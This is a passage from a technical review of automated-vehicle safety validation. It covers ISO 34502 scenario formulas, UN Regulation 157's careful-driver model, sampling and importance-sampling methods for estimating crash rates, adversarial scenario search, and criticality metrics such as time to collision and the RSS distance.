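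The researchers' early formulas lacked the "initially safe" part, and most of them matched certain recordings trivially because of how the operator "until" works. The statement "the car keeps its lane until danger arises" requires lane-keeping only up to the moment of danger. If a recording begins with two cars already too close, danger is present from the start, so the statement is true whatever the cars do. The researchers therefore require a safe phase first, which they set to 0.6 seconds in their experiments.

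The formulas were tested on highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. At some point, 99,656 pairs of cars were too close, but only 32,398 of these pairs had a safe phase beforehand. The drone films a limited stretch of road, so many pairs are already too close when they enter the picture. The formulas matched 24,038 of the 32,398 pairs, or 74.2%.

Reimann and colleagues attribute many of the misses to ISO's wording. The standard describes acceleration and deceleration as differences in speed between the vehicles, so a car that brakes while still faster than the subject vehicle does not count as decelerating. Yet its braking can make the gap too short, because the safe distance grows as the car in front slows down. When the researchers also counted actual braking or accelerating, the share rose to 93.5%. It reached 96.1% when they also included cars that partly overlap lengthwise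 and cars that cut in dangerously behind the subject vehicle. They propose extending the standard's descriptions with both changes.

This is useful evidence that a small grid can describe nearly all the ways two cars get too close on a main roadway. The evidence covers only seven of the 24 scenarios, because the recordings include no slip roads and the software could not yet handle three vehicles. The 96.1% also relies on the researchers' own definition of danger, which includes a car travelling 45 metres behind another at 100 km/h, even though that is not close to a crash.

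The formulas are much less suitable for counting. A slow car that cuts in matches number 1, and may match number 4 a moment later. With the original wording, the 24,038 matching pairs produced 52,594 matches, an average of more than two each. Counts also depend on how a study defines a cut-in and whether it counts only dangerous ones. Reimann and colleagues found 9,364 cut-ins with the extended formulas, while earlier studies of the same data set found 144, 1,017 and 7,219. Any estimate of a scenario's exposure depends on these choices.

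### Which crashes count as failures

Developers also need a criterion for passing the scenarios, and ISO offers two ways to set one. They can set a maximum rate, such as no hazardous behaviour in a given number of hours. Or they can require the system to prevent every accident that a reference model, such as a competent and careful human driver, would prevent.

The reference model fits a principle that the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations set out in 2019. Automated vehicles must not cause accidents with injuries or deaths that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". Nakamura (2024), in a review for the journal of the Japan Automobile Research Institute, presents ISO 34502 as a framework for putting this principle into practice. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association treats the two adjectives as independent, which gives four cases:

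| | Preventable | Unpreventable |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable | The system must avoid the crash | The system should reduce the harm |
| Unforeseeable | Developers collect such events and improve the system | Insurance and similar measures deal with the consequences |

The association evaluates only the top left cell. It also excludes situations where the danger is still latent, such as driving behind a lorry whose load looks likely to fall. It considers anticipating such dangers a matter for competition between manufacturers. A system that moves away from the lorry early therefore gets no credit in these tests.

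### A careful driver in numbers

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) shows how to define "preventable" precisely. It governs the approval of automated lane keeping systems, which drive on motorways and similar roads without constant supervision. The regulation limited these systems to 60 km/h when it took effect in January 2021, but the 2023 version allows up to 130 km/h.

Under the regulation, an active system must not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. An annex draws the line for "preventable" by simulating a competent and careful human driver in three scenarios: a cut-in, a cut-out and sudden braking by the car in front. It offers two driver models as guidance. In the simpler one, the driver can only brake, and reacts to a cut-in as follows:

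1. Cars normally wander a little within their lanes, so the driver ignores another car until its centre is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane.
2. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk.
3. Another 0.75 seconds pass before the driver's car begins to slow down.
4. The braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s².

In the cut-in from the previous section, the subject vehicle drives at 30 m/s and the other car at 20 m/s, so the gap closes at 10 m/s. In the 1.15 seconds before the careful driver starts braking, the gap shrinks by 1.15 × 10 = 11.5 metres. If the brakes reached full force immediately, the driver would need another 10² / (2 × 7.6) ≈ 6.6 metres to match the other car's speed, so the crash would be preventable if the initial gap were more than about 18 metres. With the gradual build-up in braking that the regulation specifies, the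 limit is about 21 metres.

| Closing speed | Gap lost before braking | Limit without build-up | Limit with build-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 5.8 m | 7.4 m | 8.8 m |
| 10 m/s | 11.5 m | 18.1 m | 21.0 m |
| 20 m/s | 23.0 m | 49.3 m | 55.2 m |

These limits apply to the gap when the other car leaves its wandering zone, before it crosses the lane marking. If the lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 1.8 metres, the car still has to move 0.475 metres sideways to reach the marking. At a sideways speed of 1 m/s, the gap closes by almost 5 metres during that movement, so the 18-metre limit becomes about 13 metres at the marking. At half the sideways speed, the limit at the marking is less than 9 metres. Whether a cut-in with a given gap at the marking is preventable can therefore depend on how abruptly the other driver steers.

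Whether an ordinary cut-in counts as avoidable can also depend on when the simulation starts counting the driver's reaction time. Under the regulation, a cut-in poses a danger of collision once the time to collision falls below two seconds, which at a closing speed of 10 m/s means a gap of 20 metres. With the gradual build-up of braking, a simulated driver who waited for that point would brake slightly too late to avoid a crash, even if the other car had cut in 30 metres ahead.

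The more elaborate model assumes an anticipating driver, who starts to respond when the other car's sideways movement and the distance between the vehicles together indicate a risk, then brakes in proportion to that risk. The reaction time is 0.75 seconds, comfortable braking is 4 m/s² and maximum braking is 6 m/s². In the example, again ignoring brake build-up, the driver can avoid a crash if the gap is at least 7.5 + 10² / (2 × 6) ≈ 16 metres when the response starts. This driver does slightly better than the simpler one, despite braking less hard, because the model adds no separate 0.4 seconds for recognising the risk.

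A system is not automatically excused for a crash that a human could not have prevented. The United Nations expects automated systems to avoid some of these crashes, and the regulation requires a system to avoid any collision it can safely avoid without causing another.

Both simulated drivers know exactly where the other car is. Testers may add lighting and weather to the scenario's parameters, but the annex gives no slower reaction times for a driver at dusk. This simplification makes the criterion strict in poor light. It also makes the criterion usable for any architecture, since whether the system should have avoided the crash depends only on the vehicles' movements.

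### Foreseeable as a frequency

The annex has no comparable model for "foreseeable". Japanese researchers have fitted a distribution to each parameter in recorded traffic and taken the range that contains, for instance, 99% of the values. De Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), in *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*, avoid two assumptions of that method, namely that the parameters are independent and that each follows a particular type of distribution. They also express the limit per hour of driving. A range of parameter values counts as foreseeable if scenarios outside it occur only ε times per hour:

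(scenarios per hour) × (share of scenarios outside the range) = ε

The data come from 20 drivers who each drove a 50-kilometre route six times in a car with three radars and a camera. The 63 hours of driving included 297 cut-ins, or 4.71 per hour. With ε set to 0.1, the range can leave out 0.1 / 4.71 ≈ 2.1% of cut-ins. One such range includes gaps down to 3.1 metres and cars that cut in at 70% of the subject vehicle's speed or more. With ε set to 0.01, the limits move to 0.9 metres and 10%. If the subject vehicle drives at 30 m/s, the slowest foreseeable car drives at 21 m/s when ε is 0.1 and at 3 m/s when ε is 0.01.

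De Gelder and Op den Camp repeated the calculation with extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that extrapolates from the most extreme observations. They applied it to the speed ratio alone and obtained lower limits of 81% and 42%. The difference between 10% and 42% is large, even allowing for the fact that only the first method includes the gap. A limit for events that happen once in 100 hours has to be extrapolated from their 63 hours of data. They estimate that roughly 1/ε hours are needed, so a limit of one event per million hours would take about a million hours of recordings. They drove their route in daylight and good weather, so the recordings would not be suitable for a system that also drives at night.

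They also treat whether a crash is preventable as a probability. Their simulated driver's reaction time varies around an average of 0.92 seconds, so the same concrete scenario can end in a crash in only some runs. They estimate the average crash probability for three scenario categories with importance sampling, which concentrates the simulations on dangerous cases.

| Scenario category | Found in 63 hours | Crash probability per scenario |
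|---|---|---|
| Car ahead decelerates | 1,300 | 7.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Cut-in | 297 | 2.1 × 10⁻³ |
| Approach to a slower vehicle | 291 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ |

These probabilities are too high to serve as a benchmark. At 4.71 cut-ins per hour, the simulated driver would crash during a cut-in about once every 100 hours. It would also hit a decelerating car about once every 60 hours. Careful drivers crash far less often. The model probably leaves out real drivers' anticipation, and the smoothed distribution may overrepresent extreme cases. De Gelder and Op den Camp present the study as a proof of concept and call for more research on whether such simulations are realistic.

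An authority could use the results in two ways. It could require the automated vehicle to crash no more often than the careful driver, averaged over all cut-ins. Or it could judge each concrete scenario separately and require the vehicle to avoid the crash wherever the driver does so in at least half of the simulations. Under the second criterion, if the car ahead brakes at 5 m/s² and loses 85% of its speed, a crash is preventable at an initial speed of 20 m/s but not at 30 m/s. De Gelder and Op den Camp point out that under the averaging rule, a vehicle can crash in cases that the driver handles safely, as long as it does better in others. They leave open whether authorities and the public would accept this.

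For end-to-end models, the case-by-case rule seems clearly preferable. A network that reacts faster than people will do well in tight cut-ins, and this could hide cases where something in the image makes it fail in an easy cut-in.

### When perception has no output of its own

The grid, the formulas and the careful driver all use positions and speeds, so they apply to any vehicle. The division into perception, traffic and vehicle-control disturbances depends more on the architecture. In a modular stack, it saves a lot of testing. Engineers can spray water at a lidar and compare the resulting object list with the real scene. One of ISO's sample objectives caps the rate at which the perception element passes on wrongly perceived objects. Engineers can then test the planner on simulated traffic, without sensors.

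An end-to-end model has no such list to check. The term "perception disturbance" still applies, because ISO 34502 defines risk factors as conditions in the scenario, not errors in the system. Low sun overexposes a camera image whatever software receives it. But the tester can observe the effect only in how the vehicle drives, for example by running the same cut-in with and without low sun and comparing the smallest gap. If the model brakes too late in the sun, the tester cannot tell whether it failed to detect the other car or detected it and planned badly. Some end-to-end models also display the objects they detect, but a correct display does not prove that the planned path took those objects into account.

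Testing the whole vehicle also requires more combinations. The Japanese framework describes 11 perception disturbances in detail, three of them for cameras. If engineers can test perception and planning separately, a camera-based system needs 24 + 3 = 27 groups of tests, one for each traffic scenario and each camera disturbance. If they have to stage every camera disturbance in every traffic scenario, it needs 24 × 3 = 72. For a vehicle with all three types of sensor, the total rises from 35 to 264. Combinations matter for a modular stack too, since a late detection leaves the planner less time, but engineers can test this by giving the planner a delayed object list instead of simulating the disturbance that caused the delay.

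For vehicle-control disturbances such as strong wind, the difficulty depends on what the model outputs. If it outputs a planned path, a conventional controller follows that path, and engineers can test the controller in strong wind separately from the model. If the model outputs steering and braking commands directly, it must also compensate for the wind.

ISO allows developers to apply the process to the whole vehicle as well as to a component, and most of these definition problems disappear when they test the whole vehicle. The tester needs only the outcome and the careful driver's limit. For example, a vehicle fails if it hits a car that cut in 30 metres ahead at a closing speed of 10 m/s, regardless of what happened inside the network.

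The choice of tests remains a problem. Analysts searching for risk factors under ISO 34502 consider only general physical limits, such as a sensor's field of view. They leave out the limitations of machine-learning algorithms, such as misclassifying an object that the sensors have detected. ISO assigns these to a separate analysis that starts from the system's design. This division is useful because a scenario analysis that ignores the design can serve for many vehicles, which is what a regulator needs. In a modular stack, the separate analysis can examine the detector. An end-to-end model has no detector to examine, so the analysis that ISO relies on to find learned weaknesses is also the hardest to do. The United Nations regulation has the same difficulty. It requires manufacturers to list all input variables and describe how each affects the system's behaviour, and for a network that drives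 from camera images, these variables are millions of pixel values.

The car that cuts in at 30 metres might be the one from the previous section, with a large photograph on its back. A careful driver would still avoid the crash, so a system that hits this car breaks the rule. But if nobody has thought of such a car, the crash counts as unforeseeable but preventable, and the Japanese evaluation leaves out such events.

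## How concrete test cases are chosen and turned into a failure rate

A logical scenario such as the cut-in contains infinitely many concrete scenarios, because the gap and the two speeds can take any value within their ranges. Testers can run only a small selection of them. Some selection methods are good at exposing failures, while others let testers estimate how often the system will fail on the road. People can easily mistake a count of failures for such an estimate.

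### Grids and combinations

The simplest way to choose concrete test cases is a grid, where the tester picks evenly spaced values for each parameter and runs every combination. In their study of preventable crashes, de Gelder and Op den Camp built a grid for a car that brakes ahead of the subject vehicle. The grid had 100 values for the share of its speed that the braking car loses, 100 for its deceleration and five for its initial speed, which makes 50,000 concrete scenarios. Because their simulated driver's reaction time varies, they ran each scenario between seven and 100 times, stopping early once they were 99% certain whether the driver crashes in more than half of the runs.

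A grid like this shows where crashes happen, but it doesn't give a crash rate because it weights rare and common situations equally. The decelerations in this grid start at 3.5 m/s². By one of de Gelder and Op den Camp's two estimates, drivers meet braking that hard less than once in 100 hours, so a system that crashed in half of the grid would still handle nearly every braking car it met.

Neurohr and colleagues point out that testing on a grid can also miss safety violations between the chosen values, while a very fine grid produces many redundant tests.

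A combinatorial design covers every pair of values instead of every full combination. With ten parameters of ten values each, the full grid has ten billion tests, but about 120 well-chosen tests include every pair, such as heavy rain with a five-metre gap. Software testers use these designs because many bugs depend on only one or two settings. If a failure needs three particular values at once, 120 tests have about one chance in eight of including them. The tests are also not weighted by how common each value is, so 119 passes out of 120 cannot be converted into failures per hour.

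### Random sampling

In Monte Carlo sampling, the tester draws concrete scenarios at random, in proportion to how often they occur in real traffic. De Gelder and Op den Camp do this by picking one of their recorded scenarios at random and slightly shifting its parameter values. This largely preserves the correlations between parameters, which a tester would lose by drawing each parameter separately.

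If n runs produce k failures, the estimated failure probability is k/n. When the true probability is p, the standard error of this estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the relative standard error

√((1 − p) / (pn)) ≈ 1 / √(pn),

where the approximation holds for small p. Since pn is the expected number of failures, a relative error of 10% takes about 100 failures, however rare they are. For a failure probability of 1 in 100,000, that means 100 / 10⁻⁵ = 10 million runs. At one run per second, a single computer would need 116 days, and the developer would have to repeat the work for other scenario categories and for each software release.

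The formula does not depend on the number of parameters, so Monte Carlo sampling works for detailed scenarios where a grid would be impossible.

De Gelder and Op den Camp ran 10,000 simulations for each of three scenario categories. Their simulated driver crashed 9 times behind decelerating cars, 24 times in cut-ins and never when approaching a slower vehicle. The first two crash rates have relative errors of about 33% and 20%. For the third, the rule of thumb from the mileage calculation (three divided by the number of trials) gives an upper limit of 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. That limit is more than 100 times the crash rate they later estimated with a more efficient method.

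### From probabilities to a rate

A failure probability per scenario says nothing about the road until the tester combines it with exposure:

failure rate = Σ (exposure of scenario category i) × P(failure | scenario category i)

The sum includes every category in the ODD. De Gelder and Op den Camp's recordings contain 4.71 cut-ins per hour. At that rate, a system that fails in one in 100,000 cut-ins would fail about once every 21,000 hours.

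In their results, cut-ins and decelerating cars account for nearly all of the simulated driver's overall crash rate of one crash in 39 hours. The term for approaches to slower vehicles has a relative error of 80%, but it is so small that the error has little effect on the total. Extra simulation runs are more useful for the categories that contribute most to it.

The sampling error of the total is below 5%, but the total is still far too high, for the reasons given in the previous section. Running more simulations would not correct it. A developer who replaces the simulated driver with an automated vehicle has the same problem if the simulator is inaccurate.

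The formula also requires categories that do not overlap, because otherwise the sum would count some crashes twice, as would the ISO 34502 formulas in the previous section. The sum also leaves out crashes from any category missing from the catalogue.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by drawing dangerous scenarios more often than they occur and then correcting for it. Let f(x) be the natural probability density of the parameter values x, and let R(x) be 1 if the system fails and 0 if it does not. The failure probability is the average of R under f. Multiplying and dividing by another density g, known as the proposal, does not change its value:

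p = ∫ R(x) f(x) dx = ∫ R(x) [f(x) / g(x)] g(x) dx

The second integral is an average under g, so the tester can draw scenarios from g if each failure counts as w(x) = f(x) / g(x) instead of 1. If a scenario is 50 times as likely under g as under f, a failure in it counts as one fiftieth of a failure.

Suppose one in 1,000 real cut-ins combines a small gap with a large speed difference, and the system crashes in 1% of these difficult cut-ins and in no others. Its failure probability per cut-in is 0.001 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵. If the tester draws only difficult cut-ins, in their natural proportions, each run has a weight of 0.001. About one run in 100 then fails, so the 100 failures needed for a 10% error take about 10,000 runs instead of 10 million.

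Now suppose that in two of every 100,000 cut-ins, the system also crashes despite a large gap, perhaps because it tracks distant cars badly. The true failure probability is then 3 × 10⁻⁵. The tests never include a large gap, so the estimate remains 10⁻⁵, with the same standard error of 10%. The standard error doesn't reflect the missed failures because it depends only on the tests that were run. The estimate is right on average only if g(x) is greater than zero wherever a failure can occur.

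A common precaution is to draw some tests from the natural distribution as well. If 1,000 of the 10,000 tests come from it, the proposal satisfies the condition. But the chance that any of them hits the second weakness is only about 2%. In the other 98% of cases, the estimate is still about a third of the true value. If one test hits the weakness, the crash has a weight of 10 and adds 10 / 10,000 = 0.001 to the estimate, which is then more than 30 times too high. The estimate is correct on average over many repetitions of the study, but a developer runs the study only once.

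De Gelder and Op den Camp built their proposal distribution around the random runs with the shortest time to collision, then drew new scenarios from it. This reduced the relative error for cut-ins from 20% to 3%. The method works as long as the scenarios that lead to crashes resemble those that nearly do. The next section examines time to collision and other criticality metrics that can guide the choice of proposal.

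### Learned adversarial traffic

Importance sampling is easier for a cut-in with three parameters than for continuous traffic, where every nearby vehicle makes a new decision several times a second. In continuous traffic, the importance weight is a product of ratios, one for each decision, and products of many ratios vary so widely that the estimated failure rate can become useless.

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, Nature, 2023) avoids this by changing very few decisions. The surrounding vehicles normally drive as people do in recorded traffic. At selected moments, a neural network raises the probability that the vehicle posing the greatest danger makes a hostile manoeuvre. If a driver would cut in at that moment once in 10,000 times and the network raises this to once in ten, the weight of a crash that follows is multiplied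 by the ratio of the two probabilities, 0.001. Decisions that the network leaves unchanged have a ratio of 1.

The network learns by trial and reward (reinforcement learning). Its penalty for a crash grows with the crash's weight. A large weight means the test traffic produces this kind of crash too rarely compared with natural traffic, so the penalty steers the network towards the proposal with the smallest sampling error.

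Ordinary reinforcement learning does not work well here, because almost all the training data come from moments when nothing dangerous is happening. Feng and colleagues discard those moments and join the remaining ones together, so they call the method "dense". In an experiment where the only aim was to cause crashes, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. A network trained on the remaining steps learned the task, while one trained on all the data made no progress.

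The table gives the number of tests needed for the half-width of the confidence interval to fall to 30% of the estimated crash rate. The tests on the two tracks used a real Lincoln car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, among virtual vehicles.

| Setting | Natural traffic | Learned traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m per test | 190 million | 91,000 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km per test | 1.7 million | 1,800 |
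| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 |
| Highway test track | 25 million | 156 |
| Urban test track | 21 million | 117 |

In the simulated two-lane setting, the researchers compared results from the learned traffic with about 234 million tests in natural traffic. The learned traffic caused 3.2 crashes per 1,000 tests, against 1.6 per 10 million in natural traffic, so counting crashes without weighting them would overestimate the rate by a factor of about 20,000. After weighting, the two rates agreed within the precision of the experiment, as did the types of crash and the impact speeds.

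This is strong evidence that the method works in that simulation. The evidence from the tracks is weaker, because nobody can drive 25 million natural tests there to check the estimate. The stated precision is calculated from the same 156 tests as the estimate, so it would not account for a rare kind of crash that none of them included.

Feng and colleagues also saw this kind of failure in simulation. In one variant, the network controlled the traffic that generated its own training data. Crashes became more frequent during training, but the finished test environment underestimated the crash rate.

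The speed-up applies only to dangers the network can influence. The study mainly varies moving objects and road geometry, two of the six layers in the PEGASUS model, and the network receives only positions and speeds. Recordings of traffic often contain little else. CCAT's *Nature Publication on simulated vehicles that reduce cost and time* (2023), a notice from a research centre that helped fund the work, describes roadside sensors in Ann Arbor and Detroit that record each road user's type, speed and direction. Feng and colleagues say they could add weather if they had suitable data. Until they do, a failure such as the braking for a shadow described earlier is no more frequent in the learned traffic than in natural traffic, and 91,000 tests would probably not include it.

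### Searching for failures

Developers often want to find and repair failures and don't need a rate. For this they can use an optimiser that changes the scenario step by step towards a crash. The objective is usually a criticality metric, such as the smallest distance between the vehicles. Neurohr and colleagues warn that the critical scenarios may form several separate regions and that a search can miss some regions entirely. They suggest repeating the search with different starting points and step lengths.

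*Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-step method for finding crashes. First, an adversarial car learns by reinforcement learning when to change lanes, speed up or slow down to make the subject vehicle crash. Then a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and mutates the most successful candidates, varies both cars' starting positions, lanes, headings and speeds. In this second step, the adversary replays a recorded sequence of actions while the subject vehicle reacts to each new situation, so the same sequence can cause crashes from starting positions that the first step never tried.

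An adversary that only has to cause crashes can do so by swerving into the subject vehicle. Humeniuk and colleagues therefore discard crashes in which the adversary cut in or braked without leaving a safe distance, or ran into the subject vehicle from behind while accelerating. Their rules build on ISO 34502 and use this distance when the adversary is in front:

safe distance = (v₁² − v₂²) / (2 × 5) + 0.2 × v₁ + 5

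Here v₁ is the speed of the following car and v₂ that of the car ahead, in metres per second, and both can brake at 5 m/s². For the cut-in, where v₁ is 30 and v₂ is 20, this gives 50 + 6 + 5 = 61 metres. The filter would therefore discard a crash after a cut-in at 30 metres, even though the careful driver in the United Nations regulation could avoid that crash. It keeps only crashes for which the subject vehicle is clearly responsible, so it also discards some genuine failures.

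Many of the remaining crashes are near-copies. Humeniuk and colleagues compare the relative positions and speeds in the last eight time steps before each collision to find and remove them. They then describe each crash as a sequence of events, such as "cut-in, braking, collision", and group similar sequences. This reduces about 200 different failures per system to about 12 patterns, such as changing lanes with too little room or failing to brake for a slowing car, which are much more useful to an engineer than the full list.

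When each method ran 4,000 tests, the two steps together found 60% to 70% more valid failures than the learned adversary alone. Starting conditions chosen by the genetic algorithm also led to more failures than random ones, but the number of failure patterns did not differ significantly. Part of the algorithm's advantage therefore came from finding more examples of known weaknesses.

The experiments used a two-dimensional simulator with two cars on a two-lane road, and both systems tested were small networks that took positions and speeds as input. The method has not yet been shown to work on a complete driving system. A later section describes searches that researchers have tailored to particular end-to-end planners.

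About 200 of the 4,000 tests ended in failure, but this 5% is not an estimate of how often the systems crash on the road. The adversary was designed to cause crashes, and the researchers chose the starting ranges without reference to how often drivers meet such situations. The number of failures is also an unreliable way to rank two systems. Suppose a search finds 200 crashes in one system, all in situations that arise once in ten million hours, and three in another, in situations that arise once in 1,000 hours. The second system is far more dangerous. To estimate a rate, testers could build an importance-sampling proposal from the crashes, but they would still need the natural distribution f to calculate the weights.

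### Variations on a known failure

After a developer fixes a failure, repeating the original test is a weak check, because the new version may pass that exact scenario and fail a slightly different one. A set of variations is a better check if they all test the same weakness. *Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) studies how to generate such a set. In its example, another road user blocks the vehicle's route and causes a collision. A language model given only a summary of the scenario and the label "collision" produced a variation in which the vehicle ran a red light, which is a different failure.

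One method first has a language model use the scenario and the recorded run to list the road users, interactions and conditions that seem essential to the failure. The model then proposes changes to the rest, such as the weather or the route. Fixed rules turn each proposal into a scenario file, so the model does not have to produce valid coordinates. After the simulation, human reviewers compare its videos and logs with those of the original run to judge whether the cause is still the same.

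Cao and colleagues tested this method on 30 failures of Autoware in the CARLA simulator. Six language models produced 180 variations with the full method and 180 without its analysis of causes.

| Reviewers' judgement | With analysis | Without analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Same cause | 65 | 53 |
| Partly the same, or borderline | 34 | 27 |
| Not the same | 81 | 100 |

The difference in clear successes is not statistically significant (p = 0.104). It becomes significant when borderline cases count as successes (p = 0.011), but that test treats the 180 pairs as independent even though six come from each original failure. The evidence for an improvement is therefore modest. For nine of the failures, no variation clearly preserved the cause at first. Four more rounds with feedback produced one that did for three of the nine.

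Even with the analysis, only 36% of the variations clearly reproduced the original cause. This figure is not a failure probability, because the variations came from a language model and not from a sample of traffic. The analysis also describes causes in terms of road users, routes and conditions, which may miss the reason an end-to-end model failed. If the model failed because of a pattern on the other car's paint, the analysis might attribute the crash to the car's position, and the variations would then preserve the position instead of the pattern.

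### When neighbouring tests predict each other

Most of these shortcuts rely on a smooth response surface. The response surface is the outcome of a test, such as the smallest remaining gap, as a function of the scenario's parameters. If it is smooth, small changes in the parameters cause small changes in the outcome. Neurohr and colleagues question whether this holds for learned perception.

The careful driver from the previous section needs about 18 metres to avoid a crash at a closing speed of 10 m/s if the brakes reach full force immediately. The smallest remaining gap is the initial gap minus 18 metres. Tests at initial gaps of 25 and 30 metres leave 7 and 12 metres, and a straight line through these two results reaches zero at 18 metres, so the limit can be found without a crash. An optimiser can follow the same slope, and an importance-sampling proposal centred on near-misses will include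 nearby crashes.

Suppose an end-to-end model handles cut-ins well except when the gap is between 27.8 and 28.2 metres, because at that distance the shadow of a bridge falls across the other car. Both tests pass, and the straight line still predicts that 28 metres is safe. Gaps just outside that range produce no near-misses, so an optimiser has no slope to follow towards the failure.

A modular stack's response can also jump, for example where its planner switches from braking to changing lanes. Engineers can often find such a switch in the planner's code or recorded decisions and place tests on either side of it. An end-to-end model has no comparable list of places to look. The studies above do not show how prone end-to-end models are to jumps in practice, because Autoware is a modular stack and the networks in *Dynasto* do not use images. Testers can look for jumps by changing one parameter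 in very small steps, but they will only find those that lie along the lines they test.

Plain Monte Carlo sampling does not need a smooth surface. If gaps were spread evenly between 5 and 100 metres, about four in every 1,000 random tests would fall into the narrow strip of failures around 28 metres, and the estimate would count them in the right proportion. But this works only for variables that the tester draws at random. If every simulated cut-in has the same lighting, the estimate leaves out failures that occur only in other lighting, however many tests are run.

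## How criticality metrics select scenarios, and which failures they miss

A hundred test cars that each drive eight hours a day produce 800 hours of recordings daily, too much for people to watch in full. Developers therefore use software to select the parts worth examining, usually with a criticality metric, a number that estimates how close a traffic situation is to a collision. Optimisers that search for crashes also need such a number, because without it they can't distinguish a test that nearly ended in a crash from one that was safe throughout.

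*Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2021) describes several uses of these metrics. A recording car can apply one while driving to select which minutes to store. Analysts use them to filter existing recordings and to choose the most dangerous concrete scenarios within a catalogue entry. Testers use them in pass criteria.

These uses tolerate different errors. A filter for recordings needs high sensitivity (the share of truly critical situations it flags) because developers never see what it discards. Its specificity (the share of harmless situations it correctly leaves out) can be lower, since false alarms only waste time. Specificity matters more when testers choose a few concrete scenarios for an expensive test.

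### Five metrics and one cut-in

The concrete cut-in from the earlier sections shows how the common metrics differ. The subject vehicle drives at v₁ = 30 m/s, the other car at v₂ = 20 m/s, and the gap d between their bumpers is 30 metres.

| Metric | Formula | Value for the cut-in |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | d / (v₁ − v₂) | 3.0 s |
| Time headway | d / v₁ | 1.0 s |
| Required deceleration | (v₁ − v₂)² / (2d) | 1.67 m/s² |
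| Post-encroachment time | Second road user's entry time − first road user's exit time | Needs a fixed area that both cross |
| Responsibility-sensitive safety distance | See below | About 70 m, against an actual gap of 30 m |

Time to collision assumes that both vehicles keep their speed and direction, so it is infinite if the car ahead is at least as fast. If the other car cuts in at a time to collision of 3.0 seconds and brakes at 3 m/s² as it does so, the vehicles collide after about 2.2 seconds unless the subject vehicle reacts.

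Time headway is the time until the subject vehicle reaches the spot where the other car is now. It doesn't depend on the other car's speed, so it would still be 1.0 second if that car were pulling away at 36 m/s.

Required deceleration is the constant braking that just avoids a crash. The formula in the table assumes the other car holds its speed and braking starts immediately. If braking starts after 1.15 seconds, the reaction time of the careful driver in the United Nations regulation, the gap has shrunk to 18.5 metres and the required deceleration rises to 10² / (2 × 18.5) ≈ 2.7 m/s². A variant also reserves a safe headway. If the subject vehicle has to end up one second behind the other car, only 10 of the 30 metres are left for braking, and the required deceleration is 5 m/s² even without a delay.

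The brake threat number is the required deceleration divided by the strongest braking available. At 1 or above, braking alone cannot prevent the crash. The cut-in scores 0.22 with 7.6 m/s² available. On ice that allows only 2 m/s², it scores 0.83, or 1.35 after the delay.

Post-encroachment time suits crossing paths. If the subject vehicle turns left and clears the oncoming lane 4.0 seconds into the scenario, and the oncoming car reaches the same area at 5.2 seconds, the value is 1.2 seconds. It requires no prediction because both events have already happened. But it can hide a close call. If the oncoming car brakes to a halt just before the area and waits eight seconds before moving, the value exceeds eight seconds. Researchers have proposed a predictive version that estimates when each car would have arrived if neither had reacted.

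The responsibility-sensitive safety distance comes from a framework that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the supplier Mobileye published in 2017. It assumes a bad case in which the car ahead suddenly brakes as hard as it can, at b_max. The following car accelerates at a during its reaction time ρ and then brakes at b_min, the least it can be relied on to achieve:

safe distance = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / (2b_min) − v₂² / (2b_max)

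If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. With ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 6 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s², the safe distance for the cut-in is 15 + 0.25 + 80.1 − 25 ≈ 70 metres. If the following car can also be relied on to brake at 8 m/s², the safe distance falls to about 50 metres. The situation counts as dangerous only if the sideways distance is also too short, so the other car does not trigger the metric while it stays in its own lane.

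These metrics lead to different decisions about the same cut-in. Its time to collision of 3.0 seconds equals the most cautious published threshold, as these range from one to three seconds. The required deceleration of 1.67 m/s² is gentle braking. But the gap is less than half the required responsibility-sensitive distance.

### Matching the metric to the scenario

Westhofen and colleagues compare 43 metrics and propose a procedure for choosing among them. They try it on an unprotected left turn, in which the subject vehicle crosses the path of an oncoming car, applying one requirement at a time and removing the metrics that fail it. Fourteen remain, including post-encroachment time, required deceleration and the brake threat number.

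Time headway is excluded because it is designed for car-following. Time to collision is excluded because its simplest form treats cars as moving points, and two points on crossing paths almost never reach the crossing at exactly the same moment. If one car gets there after 3.0 seconds and the other after 3.2, the metric is infinite, although two real cars at 10 m/s would hit each other. The dangerous-situation test that uses the responsibility-sensitive distance is excluded because it gives only a yes or no, so an optimiser cannot use it to rank scenarios.

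A slight change in the other car's heading can also make a predicted collision disappear. The metric then jumps from a few seconds to infinity, although the danger has barely changed. The searches in the previous section rely on a smooth response, so a poorly chosen metric can make these searches less reliable even if the vehicle itself behaves smoothly.

Many of the assessments in the review are its authors' own judgement, because they found no published evidence. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Vehicles*, an online supplement, gives the assessments for each metric.

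*Advances on the Criticality Analysis for Automated Driving Systems* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) reports a check of time to collision against human judgement in one logical scenario. The best threshold was 0.24 seconds, far below the usual one to three seconds. At that threshold, the metric had a sensitivity of 0.71 and a specificity of 0.94.

Because critical situations are rare, even a filter with this sensitivity and specificity flags mostly harmless ones. If 100 of 100,000 recorded situations are critical, the filter finds 71 of them, misses 29, and also flags about 6,000 harmless ones, so only about one flagged situation in 85 is critical. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but increase misses.

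### Looking for causes behind critical situations

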